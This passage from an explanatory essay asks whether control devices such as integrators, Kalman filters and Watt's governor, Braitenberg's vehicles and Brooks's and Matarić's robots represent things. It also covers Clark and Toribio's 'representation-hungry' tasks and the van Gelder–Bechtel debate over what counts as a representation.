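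An integrator is a better candidate for representing something. Its stored value stands for the control the plant needs, and is wrong for a while whenever the disturbance changes. Without further information, the integrator can hold this value but cannot adjust it to a change. Suppose the sensor in the earlier example fails and reports no error while the value is 2.5 and cancels a constant push of 10. The value stays at 2.5 and continues to cancel the push. If the push then stops, the value still stays at 2.5, and the controller drives the plant to −10.

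The internal model principle requires an oscillator for a sine wave. This oscillator can follow a predictable kind of change, and it works without a signal as part of its normal operation.

A Kalman filter can also continue without measurements. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room fails when the filter's estimate is 17.2 degrees, the heater is at 2 kilowatts and it is 5 degrees outside. The filter's equation gives 18.9 degrees after half an hour and 20.3 after an hour, so a controller could still turn the heater down at about the right time. If the designer allows for influences missing from the model that add 0.4 to the variance every half-hour, the filter's measure of uncertainty rises from 0.2 to about 0.5 and then 0.7. These figures can be wrong too, for instance if someone has left a window open, and the filter could not detect the error without a thermometer.

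| State | Can be wrong | Used for what it stands for | Works without its object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's arm angle | Yes, given its purpose | Yes, by design | No |
| Integrator's stored value | Yes, given its purpose | Yes, by design | Holds its last value |
| Kalman filter's estimate, without measurements | Yes, given its purpose | Yes, if a controller acts on it | Keeps predicting |

The criteria of error and use give the same result for all three devices, and that result depends on what their designers intended. Only the criterion of absence distinguishes the devices, and the difference is one of degree. Even when the filter loses its signal, the room is still there. But the same equation could give the temperature for a heater setting that nobody has chosen, in which case there is no actual temperature for the sensor to measure.

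A state that fails a strict test for representation may still represent something. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) discusses an account on which a state represents something much as a map does, by sharing its structure. The paper presents the account's conditions as sufficient for representation but not necessary. The oscillator and the filter are good candidates under this account. The arm angle is a weaker candidate, but it might represent in some other way.

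### Vehicles and robots without a map

Some machines seem to need representations until one sees how they work. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts, each with two light sensors and two motor-driven wheels. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor receives more light than the right. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer.

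Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. An observer who did not know about the wires might suppose that the carts recognised lamps and had attitudes towards them. Braitenberg argued that people who see only behaviour tend to imagine a mechanism more complicated than the real one.

Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's work among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's slogan. Their own theorem covers such cases because it allows beliefs as trivial as the doorstop's, but this does not make the vehicles any more like the Kalman filter. If someone switches off the lamp, both of a vehicle's sensors read zero and it stops.

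Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real machines along similar lines from the mid-1980s. Earlier robots typically used their sensors to build a description of the room, used it to plan a route and then moved, by which time the room might have changed. Brooks instead layered simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. He argued that a robot should use the world as its own model, because it can check the world with its sensors whenever necessary.

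One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm moved the hand until the fingers were on either side of a can. The hand then closed because the can had interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, not because the arm had sent it a message. It would have closed on anything else that interrupted the beam.

Herbert shows that a robot can do a fairly complicated job without a central description of its surroundings. It does not show that the robot had no representations in Bechtel's sense, since the hand used the interrupted beam as a sign that something was there to grasp. Brooks's robots also had internal timers and stored values, but they lacked a detailed model that every part could use.

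### Absent and abstract things

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that examples of this kind leave out the hard cases. The engine's speed acts on the governor's arms at every moment, and a can is present when Herbert grasps it. Clark and Toribio called tasks "representation-hungry" when they concern something absent or abstract. A person can plan next year's holiday or, like the man in Taylor's example, search for a letter that has already burned. People can also sort stolen bicycles from others, although the stolen ones have no colour, shape or sound in common. In each case, no signal from the object can guide behaviour directly, so Clark and Toribio concluded that something inside the person has to stand in for it.

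Work in Brooks's own laboratory fits this argument. Around 1990 Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that could return to places it could no longer sense. As Toto moved, it stored landmarks such as walls and corridors, each in a small module connected to the modules for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that module through the others to the one for Toto's present location, and Toto headed in the direction the signal had come from. Toto had no central planner, but its connected modules served as a map.

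The argument establishes less about which tasks are representation-hungry. A fielder can catch a high ball by moving so that the tangent of its elevation angle rises steadily, even though the task seems to require a forecast of where the ball will land. Bechtel thinks that representations are necessary at least at a low level, but accepts that many tasks may not need the more sophisticated ones that theorists have assumed. The integrator also shows that dealing with something absent sometimes requires only a value that persists after its signal ends, which is far simpler than a plan for a holiday.

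Opponents of representation have tried to explain the representation-hungry cases without it. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, acknowledges that these attempts have failed to convince the other side, and proposes to defuse the challenge instead of answering it directly. As he describes it, the challenge is that a general rejection of representations is premature while nobody has a good account of these cases without them, which is weaker than a proof that no such account is possible.

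### Facts and words

Van Gelder and Bechtel could agree on the equation for the arms, the design of the linkage and what happens when the belt breaks, and still disagree about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Measuring the governor would not settle this, because they disagree about what conditions something must meet to count as a representation and whether the term helps to explain how the governor works.

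Part of the disagreement may also be about what form representations take. In 1995 van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation", and that the models' states and parameters could serve as representations. They objected to the idea that a system's rules must operate on representations, as a computer program's rules operate on symbols. Bechtel suspected that many of his opponents were really rejecting representations that resemble sentences. The governor's arms are nothing like a sentence, so someone who rejects sentence-like representations could still accept that the arms represent the speed.

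Other disputes are factual. Anyone can attach another loom and measure whether the engine settles at a lower speed, as Weinberger says it should. The experiments with hidden targets and virtual balls also addressed factual questions. Researchers can also change an internal state directly. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, just as if it had been running too fast. A similar intervention in a brain could show whether a pattern of activity guides an animal towards a place it cannot see. The result would be evidence about what the animal's behaviour depends on, whether or not we call the pattern a representation.
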